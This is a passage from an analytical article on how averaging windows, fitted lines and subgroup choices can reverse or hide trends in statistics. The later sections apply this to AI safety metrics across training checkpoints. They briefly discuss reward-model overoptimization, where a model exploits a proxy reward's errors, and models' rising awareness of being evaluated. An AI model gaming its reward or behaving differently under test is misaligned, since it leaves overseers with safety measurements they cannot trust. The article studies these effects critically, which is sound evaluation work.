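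The slow part also has to last long enough to reverse the slope. No real quantity stays constant over windows of every length, so suppose the slow part holds each level for L steps and then jumps to an unrelated one. Once the window covers several levels, averaging cancels the slow part at the same rate as the fast part, and the slope settles at (L − 3)/(L + 3). If each level lasts 12 steps, the slope reaches +0.6 and stays there with windows of 24 or 120 steps. If each level lasts only two steps, the slope settles at −0.2 and never becomes positive.

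The developer might instead keep only the last value in each window, for example by testing every twelfth checkpoint. *Beauty and Ugliness of Aggregation over Time* (Mamingi, 2017), a survey of the economic literature, calls this systematic sampling. Sampling this way leaves the fast part at full strength, so the slope stays at −0.5 however far apart the checkpoints are. One report could then give a slope of +0.6 from twelve-step averages, while another gives −0.5 from every twelfth step of the same run.

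Long windows also leave few data points. A run of 120 steps contains only ten windows of twelve steps, so the standard error of the slope would be about 0.28. An estimate of +0.6 would be barely distinguishable from zero.

### Adding up the time scales

Most real series vary at many frequencies. In *Temporal Confounding*, part of an online course on time series, the statistician Roger Peng writes X as a sum of regular waves, one for each frequency, and substitutes that sum into the formula for the least-squares slope. The slope then becomes a sum with one term per frequency. A term is positive if X and Y move together at that frequency and negative if they move in opposite directions, and it is large if both vary a lot there. In the constructed run, the slow part contributes +0.25 and the fast part −0.75, so the slope is −0.5.

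Peng points out that an ordinary regression mixes all these relations, although an analyst usually cares about only some of them. A worked *Example* from the same course uses daily figures for airborne particles and deaths in Detroit from 1987 to 1999. The slopes below are in extra deaths per day for each additional microgram of particles per cubic metre of air. Peng gives the annual slope as 190 deaths per year, or about 0.52 per day.

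| Comparison | Slope |
|---|---|
| All days together | 0.0275 |
| Each day's pollution relative to its year's average | 0.0142 |
| Annual figures (13 points) | 0.52 |

All three slopes are positive, so the choice of window changes the size of the relation but not its sign. The annual slope is nearly 37 times as steep as the slope for deviations from the year's average.

Peng considers both slopes correct, with the daily slope measuring the acute effects of pollution and the annual slope its chronic effects. But taken literally, the annual fitted line implies that Detroit would have had almost 40% fewer deaths with no particles in the air, which is hard to accept. Other things that changed over those 13 years probably explain much of the annual slope.

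Peng warns that each time scale has its own confounders, meaning outside factors that influence both variables. A factor omitted from the regression biases the slope only at time scales where both it and X vary. Economic development, for instance, mostly takes years, so it can distort a comparison of years far more than a comparison of neighbouring days. Choosing a longer window therefore changes the likely sources of error as well as the relation under study.

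### Where the window begins

Shifting the windows can also reverse a slope, even if their length stays the same. Suppose the slow part of the constructed run holds each level for four steps, and the developer averages over four steps. If every window begins when the level changes, the slope is (1 − 0.75)/(1 + 0.75), or +0.14. If the windows begin two steps later, each one covers two steps at one level and two at the next. This halves the variance of the slow part, and the slope becomes (0.5 − 0.75)/(0.5 + 0.75), or −0.2.

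A relation can depend on the choice of time units. Geographers call this the modifiable temporal unit problem, by analogy with the modifiable areal unit problem for maps. Lengthening a window corresponds to the scale effect, and moving its edges corresponds to the zoning effect.

Jacobson and colleagues show how much the edges of the averaging window can matter when an event has a delayed effect. Standard theory predicts that inflation will fall when a central bank unexpectedly raises interest rates, but studies using monthly or quarterly data often find that it rises at first. In Jacobson and colleagues' simulation, a surprise rate rise keeps inflation one unit higher for 10 days and one unit lower for the next 50. One surprise occurs each month, and unrelated disturbances occur every day. They simulated three million days, averaged them into 30-day months, and estimated how each month's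 inflation responds to that month's surprise.

The sign depends on which day the surprise occurs, because that determines how many days of each kind fall before the month ends. The middle columns of this table show the number of those days and the net effect divided by 30.

| Day of the surprise | Days higher | Days lower | Counted effect on the month's average | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
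| 1 | 10 | 20 | −0.33 | −0.40 |
| 11 | 10 | 10 | 0 | – |
| 15 | 10 | 6 | +0.13 | +0.29 |
| 21 | 10 | 0 | +0.33 | – |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | +0.03 | +0.03 |

The count for day 15 matches the 0.13 that Jacobson and colleagues obtain when the other disturbances are close to zero. It is unclear why their main estimates for days 1 and 15 are further from zero, since the disturbances are independent of the surprises and so should not shift the estimates systematically. The figure for day 30 is too small to determine its sign, and it is −0.06 in another version of their regression.

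Over the period studied, the Federal Reserve's announcements came on the 19th of the month on average. A surprise on day 19 leaves ten higher days and two lower ones in that month, for a counted effect of +0.27. A researcher with monthly data would see inflation rise at first, even though the surprise lowers it on 50 of the 60 days. The decline would appear one month later, because the next month's average is below normal whichever day the surprise falls on.

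The sign of the average effect also depends on the length of the window. If every window began on the day of the surprise, the average effect would be positive for windows shorter than 20 days, zero at 20 days, and negative for longer ones.

### What daily prices showed

To see whether this happens in practice, Jacobson and colleagues used daily price index data from July 2008 to August 2015 from the Billion Prices Project, which collected prices from retailers' websites. Like the economists Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson, they measured surprises by the movement of interest-rate futures in a 30-minute window around each Federal Reserve announcement.

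In the monthly averages, inflation rises at first after a surprise tightening, and the 90% confidence band around that rise excludes zero. In the daily data, the first estimates are also positive, but the 90% band includes zero for the first 33 days. The estimate then turns negative, and the band excludes zero for the rest of the 60 days shown. The initial rise is about half the size of the later fall.

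The first estimate is positive at both frequencies, so this is not quite a reversal. But averaging made an uncertain, short-lived rise the most prominent part of the result. Someone who saw only the monthly figures could easily have concluded that raising interest rates increases inflation.

The evidence has other limits. When surprises are measured by a different method, the daily response is close to zero or slightly negative for about two months, and the monthly response starts out positive with a band that includes zero. In a statistical model that accounts for the exact date of each announcement, the first daily response is negative and its 90% band excludes zero. The price index covers goods sold online but no services. The daily series measures the change in prices over the previous 30 days, and the monthly figures add a second round of averaging, so the comparison is not strictly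 between one-day and one-month windows.

A revised version, *Temporal Aggregation Bias and Monetary Policy Transmission* (Jacobson, Matthes and Walker, 2025), is more cautious. The 2023 version called a leading rival explanation an artefact of averaging. In that explanation, people raise their inflation forecasts after a tightening because they infer that the central bank has private information that the economy is strong. The revision reports that averaging can explain the unexpected sign for some measures of surprises but not others. It doesn't test the rival explanation directly, so both explanations could be partly right.

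The revision also defines temporal aggregation bias as the difference between the results of two procedures. An analyst can estimate the response from daily data and then average the estimates by month, or average the data by month and then estimate the response. Both procedures use the same data and method, so the difference has to come from the order of the two steps.

### Which way the influence runs

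Averaging changes how a series depends on its own past. In the simplest case, each value equals ρ times the previous value plus a random shock. Takeshi Amemiya and Roland Wu proved in 1972 that averages of such a series over windows of m steps follow a similar rule, with ρ replaced by ρ^m and an extra term that carries over part of the previous window's shock. If ρ is 0.99, the coefficient for 30-step averages is about 0.74.

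In another simulation by Jacobson and colleagues, averaging over 30 steps also raises the standard deviation of the surprises from about 0.17 to 0.63. The estimated first response to a shock is therefore nearly four times as large, though its direction stays the same. Jacobson and colleagues cite a more general result by the economist Albert Marcet, who found that averaging systematically enlarges the first few responses. This helps explain how a small initial movement in daily data can look important in monthly data.

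Averaging can also make a one-way influence look like a two-way one, as George Tiao and William Wei showed in 1976. *The Granularity Paradox* (Moreira, 2026) explains that averaging puts delayed effects in the same window as their causes. Economists often test for influence by checking whether past values of one variable improve forecasts of another, which they call Granger causality. The following example shows how averaging can mislead this test.

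Suppose X changes slowly from day to day, and Y equals the previous day's X and has no influence on X. In daily data, Y doesn't help forecast tomorrow's X if today's X is known. Now average both over a week. The average of X covers Monday to Sunday, while the average of Y covers X from the previous Sunday to Saturday. The difference between them is this Sunday's X minus last Sunday's X, divided by seven. If Y's average is lower than X's, then X ended the week higher than it was the Sunday before, which suggests a higher X next week. So one week's average of Y, combined with that of X, helps forecast the next week's average of X.

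If neighbouring days of X have a correlation of 0.9 and the data are averaged over two-day windows, regressing the next window's X on the current window's X and Y gives coefficients of +1.27 for X and −0.44 for Y. A researcher could mistake the negative coefficient for evidence that Y reduces X, when the only real influence is a positive effect of X on Y.

Geweke (1974) proved in *Temporal Aggregation in the Multivariate Regression Model* that when a regression has several explanatory variables, each coefficient estimated from averages or periodic samples is generally a blend of the true effects of all the variables at various delays. A variable with no effect can therefore have a coefficient far from zero, and effects can appear to begin before their causes. Geweke calls this blending "contamination" and compares it to the bias from leaving a relevant variable out of a regression. The movements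 of one variable between observations are missing from the data, and another variable may partly stand in for them.

Only very strict conditions rule out contamination at a fixed frequency. Geweke also proved that under much weaker conditions the estimates approach the true effects as observations become more frequent. That result favours short windows, but they also have drawbacks. Mamingi lists lower noise among the few benefits of averaging. Moreira forecast Portuguese public spending on computer services with ten methods and found that some did much worse with daily than with monthly data, because errors in each day's forecast carried over into the next.

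In a study of Canadian interest rates, conclusions about influence changed with the length of the interval. In 1999 Massimiliano Marcellino compared the yield on ten-year government bonds with the rate on 90-day deposits. Mamingi reports that past changes in the deposit rate helped to predict the bond yield in monthly data but not in quarterly data. In half-yearly data, the bond yield adjusted to the gap between the two rates, which it did not do at the shorter intervals. Some of these differences may reflect the smaller number of observations, since tests on averaged data are generally less able to detect a relation. Still, someone with only the quarterly figures would have concluded that the deposit rate did not help to forecast the bond yield.

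### When the sign cannot change

In Peng's sum, averaging multiplies the term for each frequency by a share of variance, which is never negative. So if X and Y move together at every frequency, their averages must have a positive slope too, whatever the window. Changing the window can reverse the slope only if the relation is positive at some frequencies and negative at others.

The slope also stays the same if each step is independent of all the others. Averaging over m steps then divides both the covariance and the variance by m, so their ratio doesn't change. *Time aggregation effect on the correlation coefficient* reports the same result for variables summed over time. If analysts sum one variable but sample the other at single moments, the squared correlation shrinks towards zero as the interval grows.

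Persistence alone doesn't produce a reversal either. For the simple series in which each value depends on the one before, the covariance between neighbouring window averages is the variance of the original series times

ρ × (1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(m−1))² / m²

A squared term cannot be negative, so the result never takes the opposite sign to ρ, whatever the length of the window.

Long-run relations are also stable. Two series may each wander without returning to a fixed average and yet stay close to each other, which economists call cointegration. Mamingi's survey reports proofs that averaging preserves cointegration and the coefficients that link the two series. In Marcellino's data, the bond yield and the deposit rate moved one for one in the long run whether he used monthly, quarterly or half-yearly figures. The conclusions that changed with the window were about short-run influence.

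Applied researchers usually criticize long windows for distorting the size or timing of an effect. According to *Temporal Aggregation, the Data Interval Bias, and Empirical Estimation of Bimonthly Relations*, a 1976 review found that annual data made the effects of advertising on sales seem to last longer than they did. *Temporal aggregation and structural inference in macroeconomics* (1987) examined whether averaging could explain why firms appear to adjust their inventories so slowly, and concluded that the resulting bias can be large enough to distort inference.

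In at least one standard model from finance, measuring returns over periods as long as a year does not reverse the relation between risk and return. Investors should expect higher returns for taking more risk, but studies have found both positive and negative relations. The original theory concerns returns at a single instant, whereas the studies use daily, monthly, quarterly or yearly returns, so researchers suspected that averaging could explain the conflicting results. Jin, Wang and Yu (2007), in *Temporal Aggregation and Risk-Return Relation*, tested this idea in Steven Heston's model, in which the variance of returns fluctuates randomly around a long-run level. They proved that the relation remains linear at every horizon and keeps its sign even for yearly returns.

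The likely reason is that Heston's model has no short-term relation that opposes the long-term one. In the model, expected returns rise with variance at each instant, and high variance today raises the expected variance over any period that follows. Jin and colleagues conclude that averaging cannot explain the conflicting studies. That conclusion is stronger than their proof supports, because the proof applies to real markets only if the model describes them well. If returns also contained a strong short-lived component with the opposite relation to risk, a longer window could reverse the sign, as it did in the constructed training run.

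## What happens when a safety metric rises and then falls during training?

In the constructed training run, a longer window reversed the slope because it averaged out fast movements in the opposite direction to the slow ones. The slope can also reverse without fast movements. If a safety metric rises smoothly and then falls, a straight line fitted to it will slope up or down depending on which part of training it covers, even with no noise and no change in the mix of prompts.

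### A curve with a peak

Suppose a model's safety score R depends only on d, the amount of optimization, meaning how far training has moved the model from where it started:

R = d − 0.1d²

The score starts at 0, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and falls to 1.6 by the end of the run at d = 8. The least-squares slope over equally spaced checkpoints from d = a to d = b is 1 − 0.1 × (a + b).

| Stretch of training | Fitted slope | Path of the score |
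|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | +0.6 | rises from 0 to 2.4 |
| 4 to 8 | −0.2 | rises to 2.5, then falls to 1.6 |
| 0 to 8 | +0.2 | rises to 2.5, then falls to 1.6 |

The line for the whole run slopes upwards, although the score fell over the last three units. A developer who reported that slope would claim an improvement while the model was getting less safe.

When a metric rises in the first half of a run and falls in the second, the two changes have opposite signs. Simpson's paradox cannot arise from comparing start and end values along one unbroken curve, because the change over the whole run is the sum of the changes over its parts. If the metric rises in every part, it must also rise over the whole run.

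If training continues past d = 8, the misleading sign can last a long time. How long depends on which summary the developer watches:

| Summary | Value of d at which it turns down |
|---|---|
| Score of the current checkpoint | 5 |
| Average of all checkpoints so far | 7.5 |
| Line fitted to all checkpoints so far | 10 |

At d = 10 the score is back to 0. The fitted line therefore slopes upwards until the model has lost everything it gained.

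Averaging over separate windows can hide the decline as well. If the developer tests the model very frequently up to d = 8 and publishes averages, the length of the window determines the sign of the latest change:

| Length of window | Published averages | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87, 2.07, 2.47, 2.07 | −0.40 |
| 4 | 1.47, 2.27 | +0.80 |

### Over-optimizing a learned reward

The constructed curve is a special case of one that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two replies people will prefer. The reward model's predictions are imperfect, so a language model that optimizes them too far begins to exploit the errors.

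Measuring this directly would take many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized replies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to d.

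They measured optimization with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the optimized model's distribution of replies moves away from the original one, and defined d as its square root. Two methods of optimization led to two formulas, in which α and β depend on the reward model:

| Method | Gold score |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n: generate n replies and keep the one with the highest proxy score | d(α − βd) |
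| Reinforcement learning: adjust the model itself to raise the proxy score | d(α − β log d) |

The constructed curve uses the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0.1. These values make the arithmetic easy but are unrealistic, since reaching d = 5 would mean choosing among about 200 billion replies to each prompt. Best-of-n also leaves the model unchanged, so the reinforcement learning formula is the one that applies to a training run. Under that formula, the gold score returns to zero when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak, compared with twice for best-of-n. A comparison with the starting model would therefore still show an improvement for even longer after the score began to fall.

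Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, which is good evidence for it. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. A larger language model gained less from optimization but peaked at nearly the same KL. Penalizing KL during training had much the same effect as stopping early.

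Without that penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The fitted slope depends on the choice of horizontal axis. If the developer of the constructed run spaced the checkpoints evenly in KL and fitted the line against KL, the slope over the whole run would be exactly zero.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements of the replies in place of the gold score. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both formulas give a curve with a peak.

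The peak also depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. With best-of-n, the height of the peak grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, but log M alone explained 99.0%, so the two formulas are hard to tell apart.

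The theory also implies that the useful amount of optimization, measured in KL, grows with log M, where M is the amount of preference data. Two developers who optimize to the same KL could therefore be on opposite sides of the peak if one has much more preference data.

These three studies give a reason to expect a peak when developers optimize a safety metric through a learned reward, but none of them measured refusals or harmful replies. Finding such a peak requires testing safety at several checkpoints.

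### Safety metrics along a training run

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve checkpoints of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers release versions from successive stages of training. The base model has learned only to continue text. Developers then fine-tune it on example replies, train it on pairs of better and worse replies (direct preference optimization, or DPO), and finish with reinforcement learning. The Instruct branch answers directly, and the Think branch reasons at length before answering.

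Each checkpoint received harmful requests from two test sets, SORRY-Bench (436 prompts) and AILuminate (1,200 prompts). Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether the final answers gave harmful help. The unsafe rate is the share of answers that did, so lower is safer.

| Branch and test set | Base model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, SORRY-Bench | 39.0% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
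| Instruct, AILuminate | 35.4% | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| Think, SORRY-Bench | 39.0% | 8.9% | 7.6% |
| Think, AILuminate | 35.4% | 13.8% | 15.3% |

DPO, which comes between the last two columns, raised the unsafe rate in both branches. Reinforcement learning then lowered it again on SORRY-Bench.

On AILuminate, the final Instruct model is much safer than the base model but less safe than the fine-tuned one. The rise from 4.8% to 9.8% is nearly five times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The other three changes between the last two columns are no larger than about one standard error. That includes the two for Think, whose signs differ between the test sets. (These standard errors are calculated from the published rates and the numbers of prompts.)

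Each of these figures comes from a single checkpoint, with no averaging, so the sign of the change reverses because the starting checkpoint changes. The stages also used different data and objectives, so the path resembles several training runs joined together more than one smooth curve. Part of the large initial drop may come from the prompt format, since the base model received plain text and the later checkpoints received a chat format.

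Five of the twelve checkpoints went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3%, after training on instruction following, to 55.7%, after training on general tasks. The base model's rate was 39.0%, so reinforcement learning could move the metric in either direction.

Latif and colleagues also retrained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests. They published five unsafe rates from one exploratory run:

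| Checkpoint | Share of replies judged unsafe | Change from the checkpoint before |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration 10 | 18.3% | – |
| Iteration 20 | 21.4% | +3.1 points |
| Iteration 30 | 19.7% | −1.7 points |
| Iteration 40 | 17.6% | −2.1 points |
| Iteration 50 | 16.3% | −1.3 points |

A line fitted to the first three checkpoints, through iteration 30, rises by 0.7 points per ten iterations, while a line fitted to all five, through iteration 50, falls by 0.8. This may be the closest that published figures come to showing a longer window reversing the trend in a safety metric, but it is weak evidence. Latif and colleagues don't give the number of prompts behind these rates. With 200 prompts, the size of their main test set, each rate would have a standard error of nearly 3 points.

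Their three main runs lasted 300 iterations each, and every 50 iterations an AI judge graded the safety of the replies to 40 validation prompts. The average grade peaked at iteration 150 in all three runs, so they used those checkpoints for the final tests. There, the run with the highest training reward lowered the unsafe rate by only 0.2 points, while a run with a lower reward lowered it by 5.5. Much as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a higher reward did not bring a larger safety improvement, although these runs also differed in their training prompts.

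Some metrics rise throughout training. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) tested how well a detector recognized harmful text from the internal activity of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same series, at 13 points in the training of its base model. The detector's F1 score, which penalizes both missed harm and false alarms, rose every time, from 50.1 after 1 billion tokens (fragments of text) to 80.0 after 5 trillion.

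If a metric never declines, no choice of window can make it appear to fall, though the window still affects how steep the rise looks. The score rose 22 points in the first 42 billion tokens, less than 1% of training, and 8 points over the rest. The score also depends on what a detector can extract from the model, and a model could encode the difference between harmful and harmless text without refusing harmful requests.

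Metrics that move together in one training run may not do so in another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from the OPT and OLMo 2 families to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They tested successive checkpoints on in-domain data (the kind used for training) and on seven other test sets. Scores tend to improve together as a model learns the task, so a simple correlation between them would mostly reflect that shared improvement.

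To remove it, they predicted each outside score from the in-domain score at the same checkpoint, then correlated the prediction errors for each pair of test sets. Two test sets could have a positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, and larger models showed no clearer pattern. The tests measure language understanding rather than safety, but the results make it risky to assume that one safety metric will follow another just because it did in the previous model.

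### Accuracy and unfamiliar images

A safety metric can also rise and then fall across finished models. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) studied how well image classifiers detect inputs unlike their training data. This matters for safety in uses such as self-driving cars, where a classifier may confidently mislabel an unfamiliar object.

One study compared 56 models that shared a design (ResNet-50) and a set of training images but were trained in different ways. It tested 21 methods for detecting unfamiliar images on each model, using eight sets of such images. Detection improved with the model's accuracy on ordinary images up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the standard model, and then declined slightly.

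| Models | Rank correlation between accuracy and detection |
|---|---|
| Up to the standard accuracy | +0.38 |
| At or above the standard accuracy | −0.082 |
| All models | +0.04 |

An analyst with only the overall figure would conclude that accuracy makes almost no difference to detection. But the evidence for the decline is weaker than it appears from the p-values, which Krumpl and colleagues report as far below 0.001 for all three correlations. For a correlation as small as 0.04, a p-value that low requires thousands of data points, so they presumably counted each combination of model, method and image set separately. Results from the same model are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. The size of the decline also varied by detection method, and one method showed none.

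The rise may not be an effect of accuracy either. Most of the less accurate models had gone through adversarial training, which makes a classifier more resistant to deliberately misleading images but somewhat less accurate. The correlation in that range could partly reflect the difference between training methods.

### Averaging neighbouring checkpoints

Scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on one multiple-choice test varied over a range of 1.7 points during the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. They define noise as the standard deviation of a model's scores over its final checkpoints, divided by the average of those scores, and signal as the largest gap between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. Tests with a high ratio of signal to noise are better for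 telling models apart.

Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints can reduce the noise. Heineman and colleagues tested this on models trained on 25 different collections of text. They measured how often two small models ranked a pair of collections in the same order as two larger ones. For the average of 30 tests, agreement rose from 68.9% with final checkpoints to 71.3% with averaged scores. Averaging checkpoints also improved predictions of a large model's score on 20 of the 30 tests. The gains in agreement on individual tests were mostly small, and agreement fell on a few by less than a percentage point. The tests cover knowledge, mathematics and programming, so the benefit for safety metrics is unproven.

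Averaging checkpoints near a peak can hide a decline. Suppose the developer of the constructed run averages the checkpoints at d = 5, 6, 7 and 8, which score 2.5, 2.4, 2.1 and 1.6. The average is 2.15. A rival model that stays at 2.0 has a lower average but is safer than the final checkpoint. If both developers release their final checkpoints, the average ranks the less safe model higher.

Averaging four checkpoints halves the noise if it is independent across checkpoints, but in this example it also overstates the final score by 0.55. The average therefore estimates that score more accurately than the final checkpoint alone only if the noise in a single checkpoint has a standard deviation above about 0.64, or a quarter of the peak score.

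When the noise comes from the test itself, repeating the test on one checkpoint avoids the problem. Latif and colleagues evaluated the same checkpoints twice with the same recorded settings. One retrained model had an unsafe rate 3.0 points higher than the original's in one evaluation and 5.5 points lower in the other. When they averaged eight replies to each of 200 prompts, the difference shrank to −0.2 points (95% interval −1.9 to +1.6). But more replies cannot remove real differences between checkpoints. If a model's behaviour changes from one checkpoint to the next, an average over several checkpoints describes a typical one, and the released checkpoint may be less safe.

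### What a start and an end value leave out

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) rose from 2% to 20.6% during training. Awareness could have climbed steadily between those two measurements, or it could have reached 40% and then fallen to 20.6%. A developer deciding whether to continue training would want to know which, because in the second case awareness would already be falling.

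Comparing only two scores can hide the rise and fall. On the constructed curve, the scores at d = 4 and d = 6 are both 2.4, although the peak lies between them.

Averaging over a window at each end makes the two values less noisy but still leaves out the middle. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), which examines AI judges that supply the reward in reinforcement learning, compares the first 50 steps of a run with a late window. It uses two measures of the harm that a judge misses. The gate-pass rate is the share of harmful replies that the judge confidently passes as safe. The passed-harm rate divides the same count by all replies to harmful prompts. The two can move in opposite directions, as in this constructed example:

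| | Replies to harmful prompts | Harmful replies | Missed by the judge | Gate-pass rate | Passed-harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early window | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 2% |
| Late window | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 1% |

Missed harm halves but makes up a larger share of the harm that remains. *Jev-as-a-Reward* calls this pattern concentration, and it calls a significant rise in the passed-harm rate escape, meaning that training is moving more harm to where the judge misses it. If the passed-harm rate rose to 5% in the middle of the run before falling to 1%, the two windows would still show concentration, despite the period of escape. A second judge scored all 76,800 replies in each run, so the passed-harm rate could also be calculated for the steps between the windows.

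## Has grouping changed the sign of a result in AI safety evaluations?

Grouping has changed the sign of results, but mostly in a weaker form, where some subgroups show a positive effect and others a negative one. Two studies from 2026 describe such results as Simpson's paradox, but neither contains a true example. The closest match is in a third study, where one model scores higher than another on every set of tests given to both but has a lower average because of missing data.

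### Compressed models that kept their quality

Developers often shrink a model to run it on cheaper hardware. One method, quantization, stores the model's internal numbers with less precision. Teams that do this may check only whether the smaller model still writes well and assume that its safety training survived. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested that assumption on 51 versions of six models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. Kadadekar scored each version on quality, using measures such as BERTScore, which measures how close a reply's meaning is to a reference text, and on safety, using measures such as the share of harmful requests it refused.

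Kadadekar calculated the correlation between quality and safety metrics separately for each model, using 36 pairs of metrics. For every pair, at least one model had a positive correlation and at least one had a negative one. Kadadekar calls this "a direct instance of Simpson's paradox", but the paradox requires the correlation to have the same sign in every model, and here the signs are mixed.

The split is also weak evidence that the models really differ. If quality and safety were unrelated, each model's correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Six random signs all agree in only 2 of 64 cases, so about 35 of the 36 pairings would split by chance. If the pairings were independent, all 36 would split about 32% of the time. They share the same data, which probably makes that outcome more likely.

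Even a fairly consistent relation would often fail this test. If each model had an 80% chance of a positive correlation, 74% of pairings would still split. Individual signs are also unreliable. Each correlation uses only about eight versions of a model, so a true correlation of +0.3 would come out negative roughly a quarter of the time. Kadadekar concedes that the split is only a "directional screen" and puts more weight on individual versions that lost their refusals.

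Some of those losses are very large. AWQ and GPTQ, in the table below, are two methods that store each number in four bits.

| Model and method | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| llama3.2-1b, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| llama3.2-1b, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| llama3.2-3b, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| mistral-7b, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

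Kadadekar classifies a version as a hidden danger if its quality falls by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10. Nine of the 45 compressed versions qualify, including seven of the 11 made with AWQ or GPTQ. The published changes in refusal are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests 220 prompts per version and a standard error of at most about 5 points. Chance can't explain falls of 55 points or more, but falls of around 12 points are less certain to be real, especially when picked from 45 versions.

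The size of the losses also depends on who counts the refusals. When an AI judge counted them, no GPTQ version lost more than 51 points. Another version of llama3.2-1b, compressed with a milder method, is listed with a loss of 13.6 points, but the judge found no loss above 8.2 points for any model compressed with that method, which is below Kadadekar's threshold. Kadadekar reports that a second AI judge left every classification unchanged, and it is unclear how that fits with the listing of this version.

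The large losses still give better evidence of mixed signs than the 36 splits do. In qwen2.5-1.5b, AWQ and GPTQ damaged both quality and refusal. In llama3.2-1b, they eliminated most refusals while BERTScore rose, though a higher BERTScore after compression may only mean that the replies changed in length or style. A team that had concluded from the first model that poor quality indicates poor safety would have approved the second. No human checked the labels, and larger models may behave differently.

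### An average gain that hid a loss

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* tested whether training a model against one kind of bias affects other kinds. It used direct preference optimization to train Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on about 3,800 gender questions from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias.

Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous. For example, a question might describe two people and ask which is a bad teacher, without saying how either one teaches. The correct answer is that one can't tell, and a model that picks a person may be relying on a stereotype. The other half add the missing fact, so the correct answer is one of the two people.

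After training, average accuracy rose by 14.52 points in Mistral, 7.56 in Llama and 3.69 in Qwen. Those averages include gender itself, and even the questions used for training. Without gender, the gains are 13.0, 5.9 and 3.6 points, so accuracy on the other kinds of bias did improve overall. But accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell in all three models:

| Model | Ambiguous questions | Questions with the fact added | All questions | Ambiguous share at which the gain disappears |
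|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11.0 | +25.1 | +6.5 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.3 | +20.3 | +3.0 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.4 | +8.8 | +3.2 | 78% |

The last column is calculated from the published changes. Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous, a share its designers chose for balance. If three in five had been ambiguous, the same training would have made Llama look slightly worse on physical appearance.

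Accuracy fell on the ambiguous half of the test and rose on the other half, so this isn't Simpson's paradox either. But the average hid the loss, which matters to anyone concerned about stereotypes because ambiguous questions are where a stereotype can most affect the answer.

The mix of questions also slightly affected Mistral's total, which rose by 6.5 points but would have risen by 7.1 if ambiguous questions and questions with the fact added had counted equally. Before training, Mistral often failed to reply with a single letter as instructed, particularly on questions with the fact added, and the published accuracies leave those replies out. Ambiguous questions, on which Mistral did much better, therefore made up 51.5% of the "before" figure and 50% of the "after" figure.

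The pattern for physical appearance looks like a single change in behaviour, with the model becoming more likely to name a person. That would raise accuracy when the answer is a person and lower it when the question doesn't give enough information to tell. This change can't explain all the results, because accuracy on ambiguous questions rose for several other kinds of bias. The experiment also had no comparison run with the same question format and a different subject, so it can't separate the effect of learning about gender from the effect of practising BBQ questions. The paper partly acknowledges this problem.

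Some of the published figures for Qwen are wrong. Its reported accuracy before training on ambiguous questions about transgender people is 83.33%, the same as its accuracy on all questions about them. Working back from the totals gives 96.3%, so the gain is about 0.7 points, not the reported 13.7. That correction alone lowers Qwen's average gain on ambiguous questions from 2.9 points to 1.8. The main finding still holds, because the figures for physical appearance agree with their totals in all three models and each decline is statistically significant.

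### One scaffold with opposite effects

A model in everyday use often runs inside a scaffold, which is software that breaks up its work, gives it tools or sends its answers back for review. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared six models' answers with and without three kinds of scaffold:

- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and simple tools, such as a calculator.
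- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticize the first answer, which the first copy may then revise.
- Map-reduce splits the request into smaller questions, has the model answer each one separately, and then combines the answers.

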